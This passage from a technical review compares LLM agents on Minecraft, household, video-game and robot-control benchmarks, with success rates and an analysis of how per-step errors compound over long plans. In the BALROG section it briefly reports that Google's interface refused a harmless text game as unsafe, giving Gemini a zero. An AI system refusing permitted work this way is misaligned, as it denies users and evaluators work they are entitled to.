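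DEPS does not reuse what it worked out in earlier episodes, whereas Voyager builds a library of successful programs. When the checker accepts a program, Voyager stores it under a numerical code that represents the meaning of its description. For a new task, it retrieves the five closest programs, and GPT-4 can call them as parts of a longer program, so that crafting a stone shovel, for example, takes a single command.

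To test this library, Wang and colleagues moved the character to a new world with an empty inventory and set four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it. The library mainly saved time, cutting the average number of prompting rounds by a fifth to a half, depending on the task. With only three attempts per task, these figures are imprecise. Removing the checker had a much larger effect in a separate test of open exploration, where the agent found 73% fewer different items. A mistake by the checker can also have lasting effects, because the agent can reuse a faulty program that passes.

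*JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) stores plans instead of programs. Each entry in the agent's memory contains a successful plan, its task and the scene in which it worked. Given a new task, the language model reasons backwards to the items it will need, such as a book, diamonds and obsidian for an enchanting table. The software finds past plans for those items, ranks them by how closely their scenes resemble the current view, and puts the best matches in the prompt as examples. Unlike a stored program, a stored plan doesn't run by itself, so the model can adapt it to a different landscape.

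JARVIS-1 also checks a plan before acting on it. The model goes through the steps, predicts the inventory after each one, and looks for any step whose requirements the character would not meet. This is useful when a mistake is hard to undo. For example, a character that starts digging without enough wood usually has to climb back to the surface for more.

On tasks that require diamonds, JARVIS-1 averaged 9.0% success and DEPS 2.4%. JARVIS-1 typically needed two or three rounds of replanning, while DEPS needed more than six. The two agents differ in more than memory, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Tests of JARVIS-1 at several stages of learning provide better evidence. Its success on key items rose as its memory grew to 425 successful runs.

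Replanning also let JARVIS-1 benefit from extra time. Its success rate at making a diamond pickaxe rose from 6.2% in 20 minutes to 12.5% in 60, because it could make a new tool when its pickaxe broke. The video-trained VPT network, after further training for this task, improved only from 2.5% to 3%. Wang and colleagues estimate that human players who know where diamonds occur succeed about 12% of the time in ten minutes. They report that JARVIS-1, like DEPS, was held back by a controller that often failed to carry out the short instructions it received.

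### Benchmarks that locate the fault

Two household benchmarks from 2020 influenced much of this research. ALFRED has 3,062 test tasks in simulated homes, which the agent sees as images, and ALFWorld has 274 test tasks described in text. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies both as using high-level actions and reporting only overall accuracy. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between an agent that misunderstood the request and one that forgot a step, such as opening the fridge, because both score zero on the task.

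The *Embodied Agent Interface* tests four abilities separately. In each test, the language model does one job, and existing data or conventional software does the rest. Unlike in SmartPlay, a model that misreads goals can still earn full marks for ordering actions, because that test supplies the correct goal.

In the goal test, the model turns an instruction into a list of conditions, such as "the fridge is not stained". In the subgoal test, it writes a series of intermediate states, and a search program looks for actions that reach each one. In the action test, it writes the full sequence of actions, which a simulator runs. In the test of predicted effects, it writes what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards.

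The tasks come from two simulators. VirtualHome supplies 338 instructions that take about nine steps on average, and BEHAVIOR supplies 100 tasks that take about 15. All scenes are described in text, so the benchmark doesn't test vision. The table gives results for three of the 18 models, in percent. The scores for goals and predicted effects are F1 scores, which are high only if the model lists most of the right conditions and few wrong ones. The other scores are success rates.

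| Ability and simulator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, VirtualHome | 36.5 | 33.0 | 42.7 |
| Goals, BEHAVIOR | 79.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 |
| Subgoals, VirtualHome | 87.6 | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| Subgoals, BEHAVIOR | 49.0 | 39.0 | 60.0 |
| Action order, VirtualHome | 71.5 | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| Action order, BEHAVIOR | 47.0 | 60.0 | 81.0 |
| Predicted effects, VirtualHome | 46.7 | 48.9 | 48.0 |
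| Predicted effects, BEHAVIOR | 60.9 | 67.9 | 69.5 |

These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the pattern is still useful. Scores vary as much between simulators as between abilities. Claude's subgoal score, for example, is 89.1% in one simulator and 39.0% in the other, so a result from either one alone is not enough to conclude that a model is good at subgoals. The low goal scores in VirtualHome come mostly from models listing too many conditions. About two thirds of the conditions that o1-preview listed were not in the reference goal.

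The breakdown of errors is more informative than the totals. In BEHAVIOR's action test, GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 36% of tasks, put steps in the wrong order in 9%, and tried something an object doesn't allow in 1%. o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, left out a necessary step in 6% of tasks and made no ordering errors. In this test, the models usually had the right general idea but overlooked a requirement.

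One of the scores can be high even when the predicted rules are wrong. Li and colleagues also gave the rules to a conventional planning program and counted how often it found a plan. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules, it found one 91.9% of the time in VirtualHome, although those rules matched the experts' with an F1 score of only 34.1. Finding a plan is easier when the rules leave out requirements. If no rule says that a box must be open, the planner can take things out of closed boxes, and the plan will fail in the real environment. Li and colleagues note this risk.

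EmbodiedBench adds vision and movement. It compares high-level and low-level actions across 1,128 tasks in four environments. In EB-ALFRED, an improved version of ALFRED, and EB-Habitat, the agent chooses household commands such as "find an apple". In EB-Navigation, it chooses small moves and turns. In EB-Manipulation, it gives numerical positions and angles for a robot arm, though the harness marks objects and estimates their positions for it. Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without images. The table gives success rates in percent.

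| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o without images | 58.0 | 56.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO (open) | 40.0 | 52.3 | 47.0 | 21.9 |

On EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o carried out household commands about as well without images as with them. The action "find an apple" searches for the apple automatically, and the simulator gives text feedback on whether an action worked and why it may have failed. A high score is therefore evidence of planning from text, even though the benchmark supplies images.

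Long tasks were not always the hardest in Yang and colleagues' results, although their paper describes them as the most difficult kind throughout. In EB-Habitat, Claude scored 96% on basic tasks and 58% on long ones, but only 38% on tasks that identify objects by their location. GPT-4o scored 55% on both basic and long navigation tasks.

They also examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures. In EB-ALFRED, they attributed 55% to planning, 41% to reasoning and 4% to perception. Missing steps were again the most common planning error. In 13% of the failures, the model stopped too early because it wrongly classed the task as finished, and in 17% it missed a mistake in its own record of actions. In EB-Manipulation, planning errors were also the most common, at 44%, but there the term mostly covers badly estimated gripper positions. The two percentages aren't comparable, because forgetting to open a drawer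 needs a very different remedy from missing its handle by three centimetres.

### The arithmetic of long plans

Small error rates compound quickly over a long plan. If a plan has n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. Suppose a plan has 12 equally hard, independent steps and succeeds 22% of the time, as MP5 did at the diamond level. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.22^(1/12), or about 88%. To succeed 90% of the time overall, the agent would need a success rate of 0.9^(1/12), or about 99.1%, on each step. The failure rate per step would have to fall from about 12% to about 0.9%.

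| Success per step | 12 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 22% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 95% | 54% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 89% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of plan length using a minimal version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Each map is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between, so the solution is to repeat the same move the right number of times. The corridors range from 5 to 100 squares, in four orientations, and the model has to write out the whole solution without trying any moves.

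DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B did fairly well on short corridors, got worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and failed almost completely on long corridors. In many of the failed attempts, the model repeated the same reasoning until it reached its output limit.

Monti and colleagues suggest that a constant chance of miscounting at each step may explain this curve, but this doesn't fit well. With a 1% error rate per step, accuracy would be 95% at 5 moves, 78% at 25, 61% at 50 and 37% at 100, which is a steady decline with no plateau or sudden collapse. A constant error rate also can't explain why GPT-5-mini did unusually well at around 50 moves, which Monti and colleagues tentatively attribute to memorisation. More likely, the error rate per step rises with length as the model loses count.

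GPT-5-mini was also tested with a conventional planning program, so that it only had to describe the puzzle in a formal language. This helped slightly. Its descriptions had only seven syntax errors in 320 runs, but they often gave the wrong corridor length, so the program solved the wrong puzzle. The experiment therefore mostly tests counting characters in text, which a coding agent could do with one line of code. It is weak evidence for the "inherent architectural limitations" that the paper suggests. None of the three models was the strongest available in January 2026, so the 25-move mark should not be taken as a limit on models of late 2026.

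Stronger models can keep a plan going for far longer when they receive feedback, though not reliably. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each ran a simulated company for a year, which takes hundreds of turns. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $200,000 into $1.27 million on average over three runs, and GLM-5, an open model, reached $1.21 million. Seven of the 12 finished with less money than they started with. The prompt contained only the last 20 turns and whatever notes the model had chosen to keep. About a third of the clients secretly increased the amount of work after the model accepted a job. In two thirds of the runs, the model's notes contained no list of clients to avoid, so it could easily accept jobs from the same clients again after the evidence had dropped out of the prompt.

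### How checking changes the odds

The formula pⁿ assumes that one failed step ruins the plan. An agent that notices a failure can try again. Let d be the probability that it notices, and r the probability that the second attempt works. The chance of completing a step is then

p + (1 − p) × d × r

If a first attempt at a step (p) and a retry (r) each succeed 88% of the time, and the agent detects every failure, allowing one retry raises the success rate per step to 98.6%. A 12-step plan then succeeds 84% of the time instead of 22%. If the agent notices only 80% of its failures, the plan succeeds 65% of the time. With perfect detection and two retries per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. Checking for failures and retrying can therefore improve results as much as making the agent much more accurate.

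These gains depend on r, which can be far below p. An agent that puts cobblestone in the furnace will fail again for the same reason, so r is zero until it identifies the cause. DEPS's explanations are useful because they can help the agent do this. Retries also take time, and they can't undo some errors, such as pushing a Sokoban box into a corner. A check before acting, like the one in JARVIS-1, is more useful for permanent errors.

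Failures are rarely independent. A character that starts far from any trees will struggle to make every wooden item, so failures cluster in unlucky episodes, and the overall success rate can be higher than pⁿ. It can also be lower, because an early mistake may leave the character short of time or materials for later steps.

There is good evidence that checking helps, although the size of the effect varies. Removing the simulator's feedback lowered GPT-4o's success on basic EB-ALFRED tasks by 10 percentage points and Claude's by 8.

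An agent can also replan too much. *SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a strategy game modelled on Civilization, where the player manages cities, research, diplomacy and an army from shared resources. Agents that wrote a single plan for all of these areas tended to overreact to an approaching army and neglect slow investments such as granaries. The paper's agent, also called SAGA, writes a separate plan for each area, so an attack changes the military plan but not the plan for building cities. It reviews its goals every six turns, or immediately if enemy units appear near a city, and after an emergency review it waits five turns before allowing another. SAGA had the highest average final score of the six agents compared, and only SAGA scored significantly higher than every other agent on city development.

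## Playing video games from the screen

Most of the game agents described so far received at least part of the scene as text, and the game usually did not advance while they planned. People playing a console game have neither advantage. They have to read health bars and judge distances from the screen, remember the location of a cave they saw an hour ago, and jump before an enemy reaches them.

Three benchmarks add these demands in different combinations. BALROG (Paglieri and colleagues) tests long games but describes the scene in text, with or without a picture. VideoGameBench (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) omits the text description and uses commercial games from the 1990s, most of which keep running while the model computes its next move. LiveCraft (Xie and colleagues, released November 2026) does the same with Minecraft, for up to ten hours at a time.

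| Benchmark | What the agent sees | What it may do | What the score measures | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | Text, optionally with a picture of the current scene; the last 16 observations | One named command per turn | Tasks completed or progress made, from 0 to 100 | No human score; human games set the NetHack scale |
| VideoGameBench | The game screen | Button presses, keys and mouse | How far into a walkthrough video the agent's last checkpoint appears | No human score; the video sets the scale |
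| LiveCraft (main setting) | Screenshots of 960 × 540 pixels | Keyboard and mouse, for up to 20 seconds per call | Share of checkpoints or map points | No human score; videos show full-score play on 20 maps |

### BALROG and the long game of NetHack

BALROG's six games range from very easy to extremely hard for people. In BabyAI, which people master in seconds, the agent walks around a small grid following instructions such as "go to the blue ball". In Baba Is AI, a puzzle game, the player changes the rules by pushing words around. MiniHack consists of short tasks built from NetHack, and NetHack itself takes people years to master. The other two games are Crafter and the text-only TextWorld.

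When the benchmark launched in November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6% across the six games with text alone, and GPT-4o 32.3%. Adding a picture of the current scene lowered GPT-4o's average to 22.6%, while Claude's was 35.5%. The averages with pictures leave out TextWorld, which has no graphics, so small differences between the two conditions mean little. Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to gain from pictures, going from 21.0% to 25.8%, but it had scored zero on TextWorld because Google's interface flagged the game as unsafe. Without that zero, its text average would have been 25.2%.

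The models received the picture in addition to the text description, so GPT-4o's drop is evidence that images distracted it, not that it was unable to play by sight.

For NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues replaced the game's own score with a measure based on human games. It looks up how often human players who reached a given point went on to win:

progress = the larger of P(win | deepest dungeon level) and P(win | highest experience level)

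BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page sets the starting point at 0% and a win at 100%. A score of 20% means that about one in five human games that got as far ended in a win, not that the agent finished a fifth of the game. The score may also overstate an agent's chance of winning, because a weak character that runs down the stairs gets the same credit as a well-equipped one on the same level, although its chance is surely much lower.

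At launch, o1-preview had the best average, 1.57%, and the best game reached only the third of more than 50 dungeon levels. GPT-6 Astra now has the best game on the leaderboard, at 20.6%. That is the highest of five games, so it isn't directly comparable to an average, but the improvement is clearly large.

A game of NetHack can take more than 10,000 actions, and BALROG's standard agent sees only the last 16 observations. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer memory in *PRO-LONG*. Their software writes every action, with the agent's plan and the resulting screen, to a log file. The model runs as a coding agent and uses text search or short Python programs to query the log, so it can look up how it died three games ago without keeping that game in its prompt. The comparison agent has the same tools and may write its own notes, but has no log.

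Each agent played five games in a row. The best of the five scores averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it for GPT-5.6, and 11.3% and 5.1% for Kimi K3. The log helped only modestly in the first game, when there were no earlier games to search. The best single result across a set of five games was 40.8%.

All five games in a set used the same random seed, the number from which NetHack generates its dungeon, so at least part of the dungeon was probably the same each time. The agent may therefore have improved by looking up where the stairs were as well as by learning to play better. A sixth game on a new seed would help separate these two effects.

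### VideoGameBench: ten commercial games

VideoGameBench tests models on ten games, including the shooter *Doom II*, the racing game *The Need for Speed* and the role-playing game *Pokémon Crystal*. Three of the games are secret, to discourage agents built for particular titles. The model receives the raw screen and a description of the controls and the goal, and it may keep written notes. The rules forbid hints, maps drawn over the screen, and data from the game's memory.

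To score an agent, the software takes images of level endings from walkthrough videos and reduces each to a short code that similar images share. It compares these codes with the code for every frame of the agent's game. An agent whose furthest match appears 4.8% of the way through the video scores 4.8%.

At the benchmark's launch in May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared first place with 0.48%. Both had reached one checkpoint, in *Kirby's Dream Land*, and scored zero on the other nine games. GPT-4o reached one early checkpoint in *Pokémon Crystal*, for an overall score of 0.09%. Each model played each game once, and the rules ended a game if the model made too little progress. All of these models are now old, so the figures don't show what current ones can do.

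Zhang and colleagues also offer VideoGameBench Lite, in which the game pauses while the model thinks. The best score there was more than three times as high, at 1.6%, but only because the same 4.8% on Kirby was averaged over three games instead of ten. Claude and Gemini reached the same checkpoint with and without the pause. Only GPT-4o reached a checkpoint in the paused version that it had missed in real time. Zhang and colleagues report that every model played considerably better with the pause, based partly on finer scores they assigned by hand, but the main scores provide little evidence of this.

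Slow responses can't fully explain the low scores, because models did no better on *Pokémon Crystal*, *Civilization* and *The Incredible Machine*, which wait for the player even in the standard version. In *Zelda: Link's Awakening*, models correctly noted that the exit was at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" wherever the character stood. In *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. GPT-4o overwrote its notes on reaching a new area, then walked back and forth between places it had already visited.

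Three practice games showed that the models could find a point on the screen but had great difficulty with continuous movement. Claude and Gemini both clicked all ten targets that appeared. Claude solved eight of ten small mazes and Gemini solved five, but when they had to drag a marker along a path, Claude managed one of ten and Gemini none. One of the researchers completed all three games through the same interface, so the controls worked.

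### LiveCraft: Minecraft without a pause

LiveCraft, which is much more recent, has a standard set of 29 tasks. Eight are stages on the way to defeating the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final enemy, and the agent starts each stage with the equipment needed for it. Another task covers the whole journey, which the agent starts with nothing and which lasts up to ten hours. The other 20 are maps built by players, such as mazes, puzzles and parkour courses (jumping between small platforms).

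The agent asks for a screenshot or sends an action, such as holding a key or turning the camera. Separate software reads the game's internal data to check whether the character has, for example, made an iron pickaxe, but the agent never sees that data. Xie and colleagues also replaced the screen with two sets of tools. Basic tools describe the surroundings in text, keep a map and notes, and carry out local actions such as mining a block. Macro tools add automatic route-finding, bulk collection and dragon fighting, and reveal hidden objects in the loaded part of the world.

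The next table gives average scores on the eight stages, out of 100. "Running" means that the game continues while the model thinks.

| Model | Screen, running | Screen, paused | Basic tools, running | Basic tools, paused | Macro tools, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 21.0 | 48.0 | 70.5 | 95.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 12.8 | 21.4 | 35.0 | 45.2 | 94.2 |
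| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 75.7 | 80.6 |

Each model attempted each stage once per setting, so differences of a few points are unreliable. No model completed any of the 29 tasks when playing from the screen in real time, and Claude's overall score was 17.0. The models collected wood and made stone tools fairly well, but earned few points once they had to explore underground or fight. With Macro tools and a paused game, Claude was the only model to defeat the dragon from an empty-handed start.

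GPT-6 Astra's scores from the screen were low partly because it stopped early. It ended all 16 of its screen attempts at the stages itself, with much of the two hours left, and reported that it had not finished. On the ten-hour journey with Basic tools, it stopped after half an hour in the running game and scored 7.9, but used all ten hours in the paused game and scored 43.4. A harness that did not allow early exits might change its scores a lot.

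Xie and colleagues also tested whether seeing or acting causes more trouble. With the game paused, they changed the observation, the controls or both. Replacing screenshots with text raised GPT-6 Astra's stage average from 15.8 to 27.7, while replacing keyboard and mouse with tool actions barely changed it, to 16.0. Making both changes raised it to 75.7. For Claude, text alone made no difference and tool actions alone lowered the average from 38.4 to 32.6, but both together raised it to 81.0.

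This makes sense if a successful step requires both finding the target and acting on it accurately, since removing one difficulty doesn't help much while the other remains. An agent with tools but only a screenshot still has to point at the right pixel. An agent that reads the target's position as text still has to turn the camera towards it and time its key presses.

Screenshots now help the strongest model, Claude. It scored 55.8 with screenshots and a short text readout of its position, health and inventory, compared with 38.6 with a full text description and no screenshots. The other three models did better with text alone.

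The evidence on memory is weaker. When the models played in real time from the screen, they earned 13.1 of their average 20.6 stage points in the first quarter of a run, and 13 of 32 runs earned nothing. Xie and colleagues say this is consistent with poor visual memory, because agents with Basic tools, which keep a map, continued to make progress. But those tools also make every action easier, and later checkpoints are harder, so a model with perfect memory could stall at the same point. Adding a map and notes to the ordinary screen controls would test the explanation directly. A model labelled the causes of failure in the screen runs, and getting lost was the most common, at 65 of 224.

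### What a pause removes from the test

If a benchmark pauses the game while the agent reasons, slow models have no disadvantage. In a running game, the situation keeps changing during that time, so the agent has to judge when a quick, rough decision is better than a careful one. It also has to predict where things will be when its action arrives, and find a safe place before it stops to think. A paused benchmark doesn't test these skills.

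In LiveCraft, the character stands still, with all keys released, while the model thinks. Claude averaged 188 turns per stage, with 14.5 seconds of game time between calls, so its character stood still for roughly 45 of the 63 minutes that the game ran. GLM-5.3-flash took 44 seconds between calls, far longer than a zombie needs to kill a player, and its character stood still for almost the entire run.

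Pausing the game lowered the death rate from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time across the four models, although three very unlucky runs account for many of the deaths without pausing. Even with pausing, no model finished a stage from the screen. The time limit may hide some of the benefit, because it counts real time. In two hours, a paused run covered 3 to 19 minutes of Minecraft, compared with 23 to 107 minutes for an unpaused run.

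Pausing helped much more with Basic tools, raising Claude's average by 30 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 47. Lack of time becomes a serious obstacle once an agent can perceive and act reliably, but before then the agent mostly repeats the same mistakes when given more time.

The effect also depends on the game. On the 14 player-built maps that allow slow decisions, Basic tools raised the average score from 9.6 to 28.0 in real time, and pausing did not raise it further. On the six maps that require quick reactions, the average score was no higher than 5 in any real-time setting, even with Macro tools.

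Current models can be very good at screen games that advance only when the player acts. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on six puzzle games played with clicks, drags and key presses. In two of the games, a legal move may make the puzzle unsolvable without warning. One long level took the human player 1,106 mouse presses. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 16 sets of levels using only the screen, and the human completed all 16.

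GPT-6 Astra scored only 15.8 on LiveCraft's stages from a paused screen, so the game waiting for its moves does not fully explain its success at the puzzles. The puzzle boards are also flat and fully visible, whereas Minecraft is three-dimensional and only partially observable. The model gave up early in Minecraft but never on the puzzles.

### The same model in different harnesses

The released version of *lmgame-Bench* tests 13 models on six games, with and without its perception and memory parts. Without these parts, 40% of the runs by models that accept images failed to beat random play. With them, 86.7% of runs beat random play.

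Perception and memory help in different games. In Sokoban, o4-mini scored 1.3 points with neither part or with memory only, and 5.3 with perception only or with both. Its main difficulty was evidently getting the layout of the boxes from the picture. In the number puzzle 2048, GPT-4o scored 70.4 with neither, 73.3 with perception and 107.0 with memory. Even its best score was only slightly above the 100.4 scored by random play.

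A harness can also reverse a ranking. In Candy Crush, where the player swaps sweets to form rows, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without the harness, at 177, while o3 scored 106, slightly below random play. With both parts of the harness, o3 scored 647 and Gemini 416. Each o3 score comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

Some of the help that the *lmgame-Bench* harness gives a model comes from another language model, o3. In every game, o3 writes the lessons from earlier failures, and in *Super Mario Bros.* and the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* it also describes the screen. A weaker model's score with the harness therefore partly reflects o3's work.

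The next table collects results from *lmgame-Bench*, Fox and colleagues, *LongPuzzleBench* and Xie and colleagues. Each row compares one model with itself.

| Model and game | Plainer set-up | More help | What the help adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Candy Crush (points) | 106 | 647 | The board as text, past moves and written lessons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban (points) | 1.0 | 4.3 | The same |
| GPT-5.6, NetHack (best of five games, %) | 13.5 | 24.5 | A searchable log of all past actions |
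| GPT-5.6 Sol, screen puzzles (%) | 71.1 | 88.3 | Permission to write and run programs |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Minecraft stages in real time (out of 100) | 30.3 | 98.9 | Macro tools in place of the screen |

Programs did not improve every model's score on the screen puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.7% with and without them, and GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse with them, partly because it abandoned more attempts.

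The public Pokémon runs of 2025 show how much outside help can improve a model's play. In *Gemini Plays Pokémon*, a stream by a developer known as Joel Z, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model had route-finding tools, hints about the game and a purpose-built memory. Joel Z also changed the software and prompts several times during the run, and sometimes gave the model direct instructions. The same model scored 0% on the very similar *Pokémon Crystal* in VideoGameBench.

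Both games wait for the player, so speed doesn't explain the difference. The aids probably explain much of it, although VideoGameBench also cut off attempts that stopped progressing, whereas a stream can continue for as long as its owner likes. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Claude Plays Pokémon*, David Hershey's stream from the same year, when explaining which aids their rules exclude. A finished game on such a stream reflects the combined contributions of the model, the tools and the person who kept adjusting them.

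### A fixed harness or the best one

Zhang and colleagues defend a minimal harness because they want to know whether a model can adapt to an unfamiliar game. If an engineer supplies the route-finding, a higher score may reflect the engineer's understanding of Pokémon. Keeping the harness fixed also makes it more likely that a difference between two scores comes from the models.

*lmgame-Bench* argues the opposite on practical grounds. When most models play about as well as chance, scores from a plain harness don't distinguish them, and a model that plans well may score nothing because it misreads the picture. A score obtained without notes, tools and other available data also underestimates what the finished system can do, since anyone who puts an agent to work will provide them.

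A minimal harness is also not entirely neutral. Design choices such as limiting the model's memory to 16 observations or letting it end the attempt at any time affect models differently, as with GPT-6 Astra in LiveCraft. BALROG handles the disagreement over harnesses sensibly by accepting two kinds of leaderboard entry, new models in the standard harness and new ways of running existing models.

The most useful test of an aid is whether it works on a game it wasn't designed for. LiveCraft's Macro tools raised Claude's real-time average on the survival stages by 48 points over Basic tools. On the player-built maps, Claude gained only 11 points and the other three models gained less than 4. The tools contain a lot of knowledge about surviving in Minecraft but little about mazes or parkour. The log in *PRO-LONG* is a more general aid, because it contains no advice about NetHack and also helps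 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with undisclosed rules.

### Thinking less often

Long games take a lot of computation if a large model reasons at length before every step, and most steps don't need it. *SPIKE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a planner, which reasons at length and proposes the next few steps, and a controller, which carries them out under a strict limit on text. The controller may make small corrections, such as stepping around an obstacle, but can't change the goal.

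The software decides when to call the planner again. It does so when at least one of these conditions holds:

- The controller has taken a set number of steps since the last plan.
- The screen has changed abruptly.
- The agent has made no progress for a set number of steps.
- The agent is repeating itself and has also made no progress for a while.
- Actions are failing seriously.

The software measures how much the screen has changed by converting each screenshot into a list of numbers and calculating 1 minus the cosine similarity of the latest two lists. This value is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as the pictures become less alike. Walking across a field would keep it low, while entering a house would probably raise it enough to trigger a new plan. The controller and planner also use separate memories. The controller retrieves recent actions from similar situations,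 and the planner retrieves a graph of which actions led from one situation to another.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from StarDojo, a benchmark that covers farming, crafting, exploration, combat and social interaction. SPIKE used 54.9% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for, and cut delays by 40.8%. Its success rate was 5 percentage points higher than the best competing method's, a relative gain of 38.5%, which implies rates of about 18% and 13%. On 100 tasks, a difference of that size could be due to chance unless each task was repeated several times, so the savings are more convincing than the improvement in play. The thresholds need adjusting for a new type of game, because a normal camera movement in one may look like a change of scene in another.

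LiveCraft suggests that saving time may raise scores only modestly, even when the game doesn't wait for the agent, which is when speed should matter most. Xie and colleagues ran Minecraft at half speed, which reduced the game time between Claude's calls from 14.5 to 8.7 seconds, a reduction proportionally similar to SPIKE's cut in delay. Claude's stage average rose from 30.3 to 34.5. At quarter speed, with 4.3 seconds between calls, it was 34.0.

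## Robot control: from joint forces to supervising a trained policy

Running Minecraft at half speed gave Claude more time between moves, but nobody can slow down a real robot. A robot dog that starts to tip over has to move its legs within a fraction of a second, while a language model usually takes several seconds to answer. The model's performance therefore depends heavily on which decisions it leaves to faster software.

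*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a language model's performance depends on how it controls a robot. Its benchmark suite, Embody, which Anthropic described in July 2026, gives the same models different ways of controlling the same robots. The robots are a four-legged Unitree Go2, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Franka Panda arm, almost always in simulation. The models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves. When a trained policy did the walking or proposed the arm's movements, they could find their way to a target or put a plate on a stove.

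The twelve models included Claude Opus 4 to 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. As of December 2026, all are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The comparisons between control methods should stay useful for longer, because each uses the same model and changes only its connection to the robot.

### Four ways to control the same machine

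| Method | What the language model supplies | What drives the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Forces on the joints, or a small movement of the hand, at every step | The model's own numbers |
| Programmatic control | A Python program | The program, many times a second |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | The neural network that this training produces |
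| Policy control | Commands to an existing policy, or corrections to it | A network that other people have trained |

One of the simplest tasks is to balance a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Under direct control, the model reads the pole's angle and speed, chooses a force, receives new readings and chooses again. With programmatic control, it could write a program that applies a rule such as

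force = −k₁ × angle − k₂ × turning speed

where the angle is measured from upright. The first term pushes the pole back towards upright, and the second stops it from swinging past. The model only has to find good values for k₁ and k₂, and the program does the balancing.

With reinforcement learning, the model might award a point for every moment the pole stays up. A standard training algorithm then runs a small network in up to 32 simulated copies of the task and adjusts it to earn more points. Policy control skips this training. For the quadruped, the model sets only a walking speed and a turning rate, and an existing network moves the legs.

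Berman and colleagues ran 35 trials for most combinations of model, task and method. Besides the pole, the simple tasks included a hopping machine and TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game in which the player keeps a ball in the air with two flippers. The researchers invented TwinFlipper because the other two tasks appear often in training text.

Newer Claude models improved mainly by making better use of repeated attempts, so a benchmark that allowed only one attempt would not have measured most of their progress. On the pole and TwinFlipper, their first attempts were on average about as good as those of Opus 4 and 4.1, although Mythos Preview often started well on the pole.

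Nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a program. To train a policy, they have to decide what to reward, which is easy to get wrong. In TwinFlipper, a reward for hitting the ball high would favour slamming it upwards, even though controlled bounces keep it in the air longer. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent TwinFlipper policy, yet it did relatively poorly at the game with the other methods. The best model for a robot can therefore depend on the control method.

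Embody's overall score averages the results over all the robots and tasks except quadruped navigation, so two models with very different strengths could have the same score. The scores range from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview.

### Legs need faster decisions

Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a robot's legs directly in real time takes about 83 decisions a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without reasoning first, the models made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, so they would have to be roughly 200 to 400 times faster. At a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn, about 1,200 to 5,000 times too slow.

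The simulator therefore paused while the model chose each action. The direct-control scores for legged robots estimate what the models could do if they were fast enough, and on a real robot the scores would be close to zero. Speed matters much less for programmatic control, since the finished program can run as fast as the robot needs.

The two main tests were standing up from a collapsed position and staying balanced from an upright start. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept the 12-joint quadruped balanced for nearly two seconds, whether they set the joint forces themselves or wrote a program. Berman and colleagues consider this long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good programs but did far worse when setting the forces themselves.

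These skills were fragile. Opus 4.6 could keep the quadruped balanced under direct control but could not stand it up. When the starting positions also included lying on its back, it never got the robot to its feet. The software reset the scene after a fall, which let the models try again, and only a few achieved a robust balance on the first attempt.

The humanoid, with 29 joints, was harder still. No model got it to stand up from a collapsed position, whether by setting joint forces, writing a program or training a policy for up to four hours. Balancing from an upright start improved between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7. Later models can do useful work with this robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated G1, although none of the ten tasks was to get up from the floor.

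### Moving an arm to an object

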